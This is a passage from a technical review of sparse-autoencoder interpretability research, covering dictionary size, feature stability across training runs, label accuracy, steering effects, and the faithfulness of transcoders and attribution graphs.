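Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied dictionary size more systematically. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units do not break down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity mainly on eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features.

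The first method, stitching, moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so the paper instead compares decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller GPT-2 SAE usually improved the reconstruction, and features with a similarity above 0.7 to at least one usually made it worse.

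Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the smallest SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE also reconstructed activations noticeably worse on text where that feature was active. Larger SAEs therefore contain features that smaller ones miss, as well as finer versions of features the smaller ones already have.

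Other features in the larger SAEs each resembled several smaller-SAE features, which suggested that they were combinations of them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active. A larger dictionary has room for the nine, and the sparsity penalty favours them, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

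They tested for such combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first SAE's 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about 4 of them to describe each direction. An Albert Einstein feature broke down into features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's features also closely resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features.

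Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and they recommend choosing the size that suits the task. Their evidence that dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than their evidence that features are not atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the parts it found leave out nearly half of what distinguishes the features. Even a perfect breakdown would not show that the model treats Einstein as a combination, because the model could have a single Einstein variable whose direction happens to lie close to those for Germany and science.

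### Different random starts

Features that depend on a sparse autoencoder's random initialization are harder to defend as the model's own units than features that depend on dictionary size. The initialization is arbitrary, whereas researchers choose the dictionary size and can see its effects.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, trained on the same MLP of Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their random initialization. An algorithm paired their features one to one to make the paired directions as similar as possible, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features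 were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features still had excellent labels. For example, the label of a feature for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations scored 0.87 out of 1, but the feature it was paired with in the second SAE was almost unrelated to it.

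*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives a more detailed picture from 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one SAE, it estimates the chance that another run contains a feature with a similar decoder direction, again with a threshold of 0.7. Features that reappear in at least 95% of runs count as stable, and those that reappear in at most 5% as unstable. Stability depended strongly on the type of SAE:

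| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The older L1 method gives the most reproducible features but the worst reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found it more stable than TopK. With more training, the share of unstable features in a TopK SAE fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

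Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable features, even though the stable features were active only about two and a half times as often. The two groups also have different labels. Among features with reasonably good labels, "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the labels for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones.

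One possible reason a feature appears in one run but not the next is that several variables lie in a shared plane. Many different sets of directions can describe the points in a plane, and the random start may determine which set the SAE learns. An experiment with artificial data supports this explanation. Of 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time. The features for the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, though the runs agreed fairly well on the region those features covered.

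The unstable features of GPT-2 also seem to occupy a region that stays much the same from run to run. However, this region is a large part of the space, with an effective size of about 450 to 500 dimensions out of 768, and agreement on it is much weaker than agreement on individual features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* acknowledges that the artificial data show this mechanism can produce instability, but don't show that it explains every unstable feature.

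Researchers can also select for stability by pooling features from many runs, keeping the most reproducible ones and briefly retraining them. The resulting SAE had nearly the original reconstruction quality. This makes a dictionary more dependable, though a feature that reappears in every run could still be a combination of concepts, such as "blue square".

### Overlapping and dominant features

When directions overlap heavily, training may leave most of the dictionary unused. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) attributes this to the encoder's weakness. If many directions nearly coincide, a small change in the activation can completely change which small set of features reconstructs it best. The encoder is only one matrix multiplication and a cut-off, so it cannot reproduce these abrupt changes. Features that are never active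 then get no training signal and stay inactive, which the paper calls feature starvation.

The test used artificial data with 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions. When the directions were independent, every method worked reasonably well. When they all shared a large common component, TopK lost over 95% of its features. A modified training objective, which penalises rarely used features more and adds a term that stabilises the solution, reduced this to about 41%. The comparison puts TopK at a disadvantage, because the experiments left out the extra training signal that normally revives inactive features, and the overlap between directions was extreme.

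Features can also be too active. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose that features should form a set of "atomic interpretable units", which must meet five criteria:

- No two features represent the same concept.
- Together, the features cover all the relevant concepts.
- Each feature represents only one concept.
- Every feature is used.
- Only a few features are active on any one input.

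Most evaluations average scores over all features equally. Zhang and Wang also consider dominance, a feature's share of the total activity on an input. In a typical SAE with thousands of features, the ten most frequently active accounted for 7.8% of this total, and in some SAEs they accounted for more than 30%. Across hundreds of SAEs, the dominant features were harder to interpret than the rest and more likely to have near-duplicates. An SAE can therefore have a high average score even though the features that contribute most to its reconstructions are the hardest to interpret. The five criteria do not include reproducibility, so SAEs from two training runs could meet all of them and still have different features.

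### The case for atomic features

The strongest defence of SAEs accepts that their features vary and argues that a fixed set of units exists anyway. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, begin with an assumption about how a model represents a text x:

f(x) = Az(x)

Here z(x) is a long list of feature strengths, at most K of which are above zero, and the columns of A are the features' directions. The directions must be distinct enough that f(x) determines z(x). Peng and colleagues prove that if every combination of K features also occurs, this description is essentially unique. No other dictionary can describe every text exactly with fewer active features, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many. They call the features in this description atoms.

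Their central result, the recovery principle, covers SAEs that are too small to hold all the atoms. It states that as a dictionary grows, with a suitable number of active features, it recovers more and more of the atoms, starting with the most common. More precisely, a dictionary of size m recovers an atom if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is how often the atom is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant.

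Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who has a tiny vocabulary and sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. That person might invent the word "sidewalktree", but describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" take less effort, as long as each object sometimes appears without the other.

The theorem guarantees rather little. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls in proportion to 1/i², the guaranteed number of recovered atoms grows only with the square root of the dictionary size. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more. The theory also makes three predictions that one can test without knowing the atoms:

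1. Many features of a small SAE reappear in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
2. SAEs trained on different data share the features that are common in both.
3. Large enough SAEs contain both broad features and the narrow ones beneath them.

The third prediction implies that a broad feature that disappears through splitting should return in an even larger SAE. An SAE with one feature might combine "pet", "dog" and "cat" into a feature that is active on all pets. An SAE with two features learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no single feature covers all pets. An SAE with three can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. Peng and colleagues call the mixed features "molecules".

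They tested the predictions with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on embeddings of 90 million texts. The embeddings came from two models, one from the Gemini family and one based on Llama. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector so programs can compare texts by meaning.

All three predictions held. About 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in each of the five larger sizes, at a similarity of 0.7. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across SAEs trained on different collections of text. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most, had a median match rate of 1% and a maximum of 15%. The SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 features were the best on average at detecting both broad and narrow categories in tests on word prefixes, cities and biological species.

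As predicted, the feature for texts starting with "a" stopped responding to most texts starting with "ab" in a larger SAE, then responded to them again in a still larger one. It was active on 96% of "ab" texts in the SAE with 512 features, but on 24% in the SAE with 2,048, where a separate "ab" feature was active instead. With 131,072 features, the figure was back to 95%, even though the SAE still had an "ab" feature. But when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, the dip disappeared. The number of active features may therefore matter more for splitting than the size of the dictionary.

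### Do the findings conflict?

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different things. Peng and colleagues start from a small dictionary and measure how many of its features reappear in larger ones. The 70% of its 4,096 features that reappear would make up only about 2% of the largest dictionary. Paulo and Belrose compare whole dictionaries of equal size, including many rare features that the recovery principle doesn't cover. Both results could hold if SAEs learn the same common features but different rare ones. Paulo and Belrose did find that the most frequently active features reappeared in every run and the rarest in none, but many features in between didn't fit this pattern.

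The atomic theory can also account for "blue square". Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries grew 128-fold, but the average number of active features stayed between 35 and 44. According to the theory, an SAE tends to learn combinations when too few features can be active at once, so these SAEs might have needed more active features as well as a larger dictionary.

The evidence conflicts on whether having too few active features is the main cause of instability. If it were, allowing more should make features more reproducible. But in the GPT-2 experiments, going from 32 to 80 active features more than doubled the share of unstable ones, and Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend in Pythia. Perhaps 32 was already too many for these small models, which should also cause errors. But without an independent way to find the right number, this explanation could be used to dismiss almost any failed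 prediction.

The larger gap is the choice of model, because none of the tests of the atomic theory used activations from inside a model that is predicting text. An embedding only has to summarise a finished text, while the residual stream at each token also carries whatever later layers need to predict what comes next. Peng and colleagues leave residual streams to future work. A fair test would train SAEs over the same range of sizes on a residual stream, from several random starts, and vary the number of active features separately. Even if the theory passed, that would not show that later layers use the atoms.

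## Does a feature do what its label says?

A label such as "references to coffee" suggests two separate claims about a feature. The first is that the feature is active when the text is about coffee and inactive otherwise. The second is that strengthening the feature makes the model write more about coffee, and ablating it makes the model write less. Monitoring only requires the feature to activate accurately, and steering only requires its effect on the output to be predictable, but a unit of the model's computation has to meet both requirements.

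A feature's encoder determines when it is active, and its decoder determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Training encourages the two to match, because a feature that is active at the wrong moments makes the reconstruction worse, but it doesn't guarantee a match. Most labels come from the texts on which a feature is most active, so they are evidence only about when it is active.

### A perfect match that is never active

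When researchers know or can estimate the direction of a concept, they often look for the feature whose decoder direction is most similar to it. If the cosine similarity is high enough, they count the concept as recovered. This comparison involves only the decoder, so it can't show when the feature is active. Researchers also often ignore the sign of the similarity.

Suppose that a model stores two concepts in opposite directions, +v and −v, where v has length 1. Small networks do this with variables that rarely occur together, as the work on toy models of superposition showed. An SAE has a feature with direction +v, whose encoder computes v · x and replaces negative results with zero:

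- On text about concept A, the activation is v. The raw value is 1, so the feature is active.
- On text about concept B, the activation is −v. The raw value is −1, so the feature is inactive.

If we ignore the sign, the feature has a cosine similarity of 1 with both concepts. But ablating it on text about concept B changes nothing, because its strength is already zero. Setting its strength to −1, a value the encoder can never produce, still adds −v to the activation and pushes the model towards concept B. Researchers could therefore use this feature to steer the model towards concept B, but not to monitor concept B.

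Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found such pairs in a toy model that compresses 32 variables into eight numbers. The model kept 22 of the variables and dropped the 10 least important. Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 features each on the eight numbers, a good one with 4 active features and a deliberately degraded one with 13. For each of the 22 variables, Bal took the best-matching feature, presented the variable alone in 500 samples, and checked whether the feature was ever active. If not, Bal called the match causally inert. The audit also covers a published SAE for GPT-2 Small:

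| SAE | Matched features | Causally inert |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, good SAE | 22 | 2 |
| Toy model, degraded SAE | 22 | 17 |
| Toy model, good SAE, retrained | 22 | 2 |
| Toy model, degraded SAE, retrained | 18 | 3 |
| GPT-2 Small | 7 | 1 |

The figure of 17 inert features out of 22 is less alarming than it looks. Only one of the 17 met the usual bar for a match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, although Bal's abstract describes them all as passing it. The other 16 were poor matches. Most of the 17 were inert because other features kept taking the encoder's k places. When Bal retrained the SAEs under stricter control of numerical variation, 18 of the degraded SAE's 22 matches passed the bar, up from roughly a tenth, and 3 of those 18 were inert. These rates changed too much between two runs of the same set-up to show how common the problem is.

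The two inert matches in the good SAE both had a cosine similarity above 0.999 and came from pairs of variables stored in opposite directions. In one pair, the feature was active on every sample of one variable and on none of the other. Yet setting the feature to a negative strength raised the output for the other variable about 310 times as much as it changed the remaining outputs on average. Better training would not remove such matches, because a better SAE learns the shared direction more precisely.

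However, the result concerns individual features, not the whole SAE. A feature's strength is never negative, so a feature with direction +v can't help reconstruct −v. An SAE that reconstructs both concepts well presumably uses other features for concept B, and one of those might be a good monitor. Bal examined only the closest match for each variable, which could have been the wrong one of two nearly equal candidates. Requiring a positive cosine similarity would rule out these false matches before any experiment.

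The evidence from GPT-2 Small is limited. Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts, estimated each concept's direction from the difference between average activations with and without it, and lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5. Only seven concepts met it, so the one inert match is weak evidence of how common inert matches are. One feature was also the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which suggests that the estimated directions were crude or that the feature was not specific.

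Bal is a solo independent researcher, and the retrained results come from a single run of a toy model. The audit shows that a near-perfect geometric match can fail completely as a monitor, but not that this happens often in language models. Bal recommends testing reading for monitoring and writing for steering, and repeating the relevant test whenever the SAE is retrained. This advice holds whether or not such failures are common.

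### Features that miss new examples

Most features activate on at least some texts that contain their concept, so the more common question is how often they fail to. A feature labeled "harmful requests" might activate on nearly all harmful requests or on only an arbitrary few, and its top-activating texts could look the same in both cases.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on a new text similar to those that activate it. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages on which it was active. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten similar passages, and the sensitivity score was the share of these that activated the feature. GPT-4.1-mini saw only the original passages, not a label for the feature. If it had been given a label, a low score could have meant either that the feature was unreliable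 or that the label was too broad.

They applied this test to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. Among 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. These shares are smaller than the paper's phrase "many interpretable features" might suggest. But the interpretability score was a weak predictor of which features would fail, as its correlation with sensitivity was only 0.24.

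The features could have failed to activate because the new passages were poor examples, so human judges compared some of them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. Evidently, the features failed to activate on texts that people would expect to activate them. One known cause is absorption, where a more specific feature activates in place of a broad one on some of the texts that fit the broad one's label.

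Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The same trend appeared in seven types of SAE. This drawback matters because researchers often want large dictionaries for their more specific features.

These averages are probably too high. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were active fewer than 15 times in two million tokens, and features that often became inactive when a passage was cut to about 20 tokens. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs. A monitor for unusual behaviour might need rare features and features that depend on long contexts, but their sensitivity remains unknown.

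### Labels that name the wrong concept

A feature can also be reliable while its label is wrong. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) partly reproduced Anthropic's results on Claude 3 Sonnet, using the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

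Another feature, in layer 29, had the label "references to coffee" but was also active on the word "coffin". Ronge and colleagues then gave the model a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something. The model normally continued with "coffin", but it wrote "casket" when they pushed the feature strongly in the negative direction. The feature's activations and its effect on the output were consistent with each other, but the label was wrong for both. The feature represents the letters "coff", which appear most often in "coffee".

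They found several other ways in which labels mislead:

- Three features in different layers had exactly the same label, "references to coffee", but were active on different words and had different effects on the output.
- A feature for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison".
- A feature with a label about climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens.
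- A tennis feature at a low steering strength changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer. The model chose tennis only when they doubled the strength.

These are hand-picked examples, and Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a representative sample. The examples show that a plausible label is not enough reason to rely on a feature, but they can't be used to estimate how many labels are wrong.

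In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate whether labels fit the features they describe, for all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Their system shows experts three labels for each feature, written by three different language models, along with the passages that activate the feature and several automated scores. The experts first look for pairs of features that divide one concept arbitrarily, then decide whether the labels fit each remaining feature. If the labels don't fit, the experts decide whether they failed to describe a pattern of spelling or of meaning, or whether the feature was noisy and had no pattern. After an expert has judged a few cases, a classifier extends the judgements to the rest.

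Three experts each completed this process in about two hours. Labels adequately explained 45% to 51% of the features. The experts put most of the others in the noisy category, so they blamed the SAE more often than the language models that wrote the labels. Better labels would not fix these features. Arbitrary division was rare but hard to notice. For example, one feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both labels were accurate, and the gap became visible only when an expert compared the two features.

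The percentages are much less certain than the number of features suggests. Each expert placed only 85 to 106 features in a final category, and the classifier categorised the rest. To check the results, one author, assisted by Claude Opus 4.8, independently categorised 233 features. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages a score over the five categories, counting both missed and mistaken assignments. A perfect score is 1. The experts' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The 233 features were harder to categorise than average, so the classifier may have done better on the others.

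The classifier may also have overstated how many features are noisy. Among the features that the experts categorised by hand, 18% to 24% were noisy, but the figure was 43% to 46% after the classifier had finished. The hand-checked features were not a random sample, so this difference does not prove that the classifier exaggerated the problem. The finding that noise is the most common failure is firmer, since all three experts reached it. A version of the process that used only automated scores missed much of the noise, classifying 58% of the noisy features in the check as well explained.

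### Does a good label predict good steering?

A feature passes the third test if changing it has the effect its label predicts. If labels predicted these effects well, SAEs with more interpretable features should also be better for steering. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 90 SAEs, covering five types and six sparsity levels on three models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B.

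They measured interpretability with automated label scores and steering with the method from AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. They added a feature's direction to the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a rating of 0 on any of them makes the score 0. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5.

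Wang and colleagues then checked, for every pair of SAEs, whether the one with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score. Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs where this was true minus the share where the order was reversed (ignoring ties), was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. So the more interpretable SAE was better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, and was indistinguishable from zero among those with 160 or more.

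The comparison uses averages for whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the best-labelled features within an SAE are the best ones to steer with. A weak link between interpretability and steering isn't surprising, because the interpretability score tests only how well a label predicts when a feature activates.

Wang and colleagues suspected that many features have little effect on the output, and proposed a way to find the ones that do. They amplify a feature and measure how the model's confidence in its next token changes:

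ΔC = −log p_after − (−log p_before)

Here p is the probability of the most likely next token. If amplifying a feature raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.8, ΔC is about −0.47. The method selects features with large changes in either direction and makes no use of their labels. The table compares it with an earlier method by Arad and colleagues, which selects features that make their associated words more likely:

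| Model | No selection | Associated words | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The paper describes this as a 52.52% improvement over the earlier method, but that figure is the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. The new method's scores were 41%, 37% and 13% higher than the earlier method's, or about 30% on average. Some of that gain may come from trying several groups of features and keeping the group that steers best. Even the best scores are low on a scale that ends at 2.

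After this selection, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Researchers who want to steer a model should therefore choose features by their measured effects, though a readable label still helps in deciding which features to try.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Instead of collecting texts, one can also calculate what a feature is connected to. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare a feature's encoder and decoder weights with the weights of the language model around it. This requires no text and no language model to write labels. They make three main comparisons:

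- Multiplying the encoder weights by the vector for each input token shows which tokens would tend to activate the feature.
- The decoder direction shows which words the feature would make more likely, by the same calculation that produces word-list labels.
- Multiplying the decoder direction by the next layer's attention weights shows how the feature would affect the flow of information between tokens.

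The last comparison relies on how attention works. Each token produces a query, which represents the kind of information to look for, and a key, which other tokens' queries can match. The better a token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more information flows from the earlier token to the later one. A feature can therefore matter without being tied to any particular word, by changing which earlier tokens a token gets information from or by increasing how much information later tokens get from it.

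To see how many features are tied to words, Liu and Deng examined the ten tokens most strongly connected to each feature. They counted a feature as semantic if those tokens were similar in both spelling and the model's representation, and if the feature mainly influenced a few tokens. By the output comparison, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B passed, with more in the first and last layers than in the middle. The share depends on the cut-offs, which they set at the median of one layer, but the pattern across layers changed little when they adjusted the cut-offs moderately.

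In Llama 3.1 8B, input and output features were more clearly separated by layer. Many features in the early layers were tied to input tokens and almost none to output tokens, so a label based on output words would miss what most early features do. In the last layer, over half were tied to output tokens. The two roles do not separate in Gemma 2, perhaps because it uses the same vectors to take in tokens and to produce them.

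Liu and Deng also tested the predictions by ablation. They removed semantic features on the prompts that activated them most, and compared each with a non-semantic feature of similar size that was active at the same position. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the semantic feature caused the larger change in the score of its predicted token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other features. Ablation also supported the predictions about attention. In each test, removing a feature that the weights identified as directing a token's attention changed that attention, by the median, at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature.

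This is good evidence that some features pass the third test when their role is read from weights instead of from a label based on text. It also suggests that a feature may look noisy and still have a specific function. For example, a feature that directs attention in many unrelated contexts may have no common theme in its texts. Some of the noisy features in *DECODE* could be like this, although neither study tested the idea.

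The method traces a feature's direct path to the output and its effect on the next attention layer, but not the transformations that later MLPs might apply. The ablations also used only each feature's most activating prompt, where its effect should be unusually large.

### The same feature in different contexts

An effect measured on one prompt may not carry over to another, because later layers combine the feature with everything else in the residual stream. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) introduces Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to study this variation. The method consists of removing a feature in many contexts and recording how the scores of all possible next tokens change each time. Every removal gives one long list of changes, which is a point in a space with one dimension per token. Together the points form a cloud, and its shape indicates how consistent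 the feature's effect is:

- If the cloud is a ray, removal always changes the scores in the same direction, by varying amounts.
- If it is an axis, the changes lie along one line but can go either way.
- If it has several regimes, there are groups of contexts with different effects.
- If it has a low-dimensional span, the effects vary, but only within a few directions.
- If it is diffuse, there is no simple pattern.

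For example, suppose removing a feature changes the scores of "yes" and "no" by (−1, 0) in one context and (−3, 0) in another. These points lie on a ray, and "promotes yes" would be a fair label. If the changes were (−2, 2) and (2, −2), the points would lie on an axis, and averaging them would give zero, hiding the feature's effect. The feature might strengthen whichever answer the context already favours, which is a consistent function that a list of promoted words cannot describe.

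The shape of the cloud depends on which contexts researchers sample, so a feature that looks like a ray in one collection of texts could have other effects in another. The analysis also measures the effects of removing a feature in a model that runs on the SAE's reconstruction. If the reconstruction is poor, these effects may differ from those in the original model.

### What the next layer reads

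A feature may fail the fourth test, which is that later layers read the feature itself, even if ablating it has exactly the predicted effect in every context. Suppose a later layer reads a variable along a unit vector u, and the nearest SAE feature has as its direction a unit vector d, whose cosine similarity to u is 0.8. The feature's strength is d · x.

When the activation is u, the later layer reads u · u = 1, and the feature is active at 0.8. Ablating the feature subtracts 0.8d, after which the later layer reads

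u · (u − 0.8d) = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36

The ablation removes 64% of the signal, and the model's output changes as the feature's label predicts. But the later layer never used d. The ablation worked because the two directions overlap. The same applies to Liu and Deng's attention tests, since a change along any direction that overlaps with what an attention head reads will affect that head.

To distinguish the two directions, researchers need a change that affects only one of them. In this example, they could move the activation along d − 0.8u, the part of the feature's direction at right angles to u. This would raise the feature's strength without changing the value the later layer reads. If the model's output stayed the same, they would know that it does not depend on the feature itself. In a real model, nobody knows u in advance, so researchers need a rival hypothesis about what the model reads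 to run the test.

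## Do neurons, transcoders or other parts make better units?

A sparse autoencoder describes what is present in an activation at one layer, but not how the next layer transforms that activation. Suppose variables A and B each have a strength of 0 or 1, and the next MLP computes a third variable C as ReLU(A + B − 1), so that C is present only when A and B both are. SAEs before and after the MLP could recover all three variables perfectly and still not contain the rule that connects them. Ablations would reveal only part of the rule, because removing A eliminates C when B is present and does nothing when B is absent.

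Researchers have looked for units that describe the model's computation itself. Transcoders are trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input, neurons are the components an MLP computes with, and parameter decomposition splits the model's weights into parts. The same four tests apply to these units as to SAE features: whether they carry the information the model needs, stay the same across arbitrary training choices, have predictable effects when changed, and are what later layers use.

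### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. In the example above, a single transcoder feature could add A and B, apply a cut-off at 1 and write C, so researchers could read the rule directly from its weights. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

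A later version, the skip transcoder, adds a linear path from input to output, so the features only have to account for what a linear map cannot. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compared skip transcoders with SAEs and ordinary transcoders at three dictionary sizes. At all three, skip transcoders gave the best trade-off between interpretability and damage to the model's predictions.

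Imitating a change to an MLP is much easier than imitating the whole MLP. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) modelled only how training for reasoning changed a base model's MLPs. Their adapters needed about a tenth as many active features as typical transcoders, and reproduced the reasoning model's characteristically long responses.

Transcoders have no obvious advantage on the second test. Like SAEs, they are dictionaries trained to be sparse from a random initialization, and these conditions produce splitting, absorption and unstable features in SAEs.

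### Replacement models and attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic researchers used transcoders to trace computations through a whole model. They used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), in which a feature takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If several layers strengthen the same variable, a CLT can represent it once instead of once per layer. The method has five steps:

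1. Train the CLT to predict the outputs of all the model's MLPs together.
2. Replace the MLPs with the CLT's predictions. The result, called a replacement model, keeps the original attention layers.
3. Run the original model on one prompt. Record which tokens attended to which and how each layer rescaled its input, and hold both fixed in the replacement model.
4. Add back the CLT's error at every layer and token, so that the output on this prompt matches the original exactly.
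5. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and discard the weakest contributions.

Step 3 makes the path from one feature to the next linear, so a feature's contribution to a later one is its strength times the overlap between its direction and the later feature's encoder. A feature with strength 2 and an overlap of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the later feature's raw value. The resulting network of features and connections is called an attribution graph.

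The match in step 4 is exact because the error terms supply whatever the features miss, so it isn't evidence that the features explain the output. Without the error terms, the best replacement model for an 18-layer research model predicted the same most likely next token as the original only half the time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph doesn't explain why one token attended to another, because step 3 takes the attention as given.

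The graphs did better on the third test, at least in selected cases. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to work out "Texas" first and then "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". They made this change in the original model, so the result is evidence about that model as well as the replacement model.

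### The right output by a different mechanism

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately but compute it differently from the MLP. Olah (2025) demonstrated this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* with a layer that outputs the absolute value of each number in its input. The layer uses two neurons for each number, one for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on varied inputs recovered these neurons. But when 5% of the training inputs were one repeated vector p, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder learned an extra feature that detected p and output all three 1s together.

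Training for sparsity favours memorising p, because memorising it takes one active feature, while using the ordinary features takes three. The memorising feature could be ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), with p as its decoder direction. On p it gives 3 − 2 = 1, which makes the output exactly right. If x₁ drops to 0.8, the original layer outputs 0.8, 1 and 1 in the first three places. But if the ordinary features stay off, the transcoder outputs 0.8 in all three, which wrongly implies that the first input affects the second and third outputs.

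Olah proposed training the transcoder to match both the layer's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature. Olah called the work very preliminary and doubted that a perfect match would be desirable in models with superposition.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can also skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) used a hand-built, two-layer model that computes whether a differs from b *and* c differs from d, where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table of eight first-layer features, including one for each of the four combinations that make the statement true. The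 CLT therefore showed no dependence of the second layer on the first, but cutting the connection between them in the real model stopped it from computing the answer.

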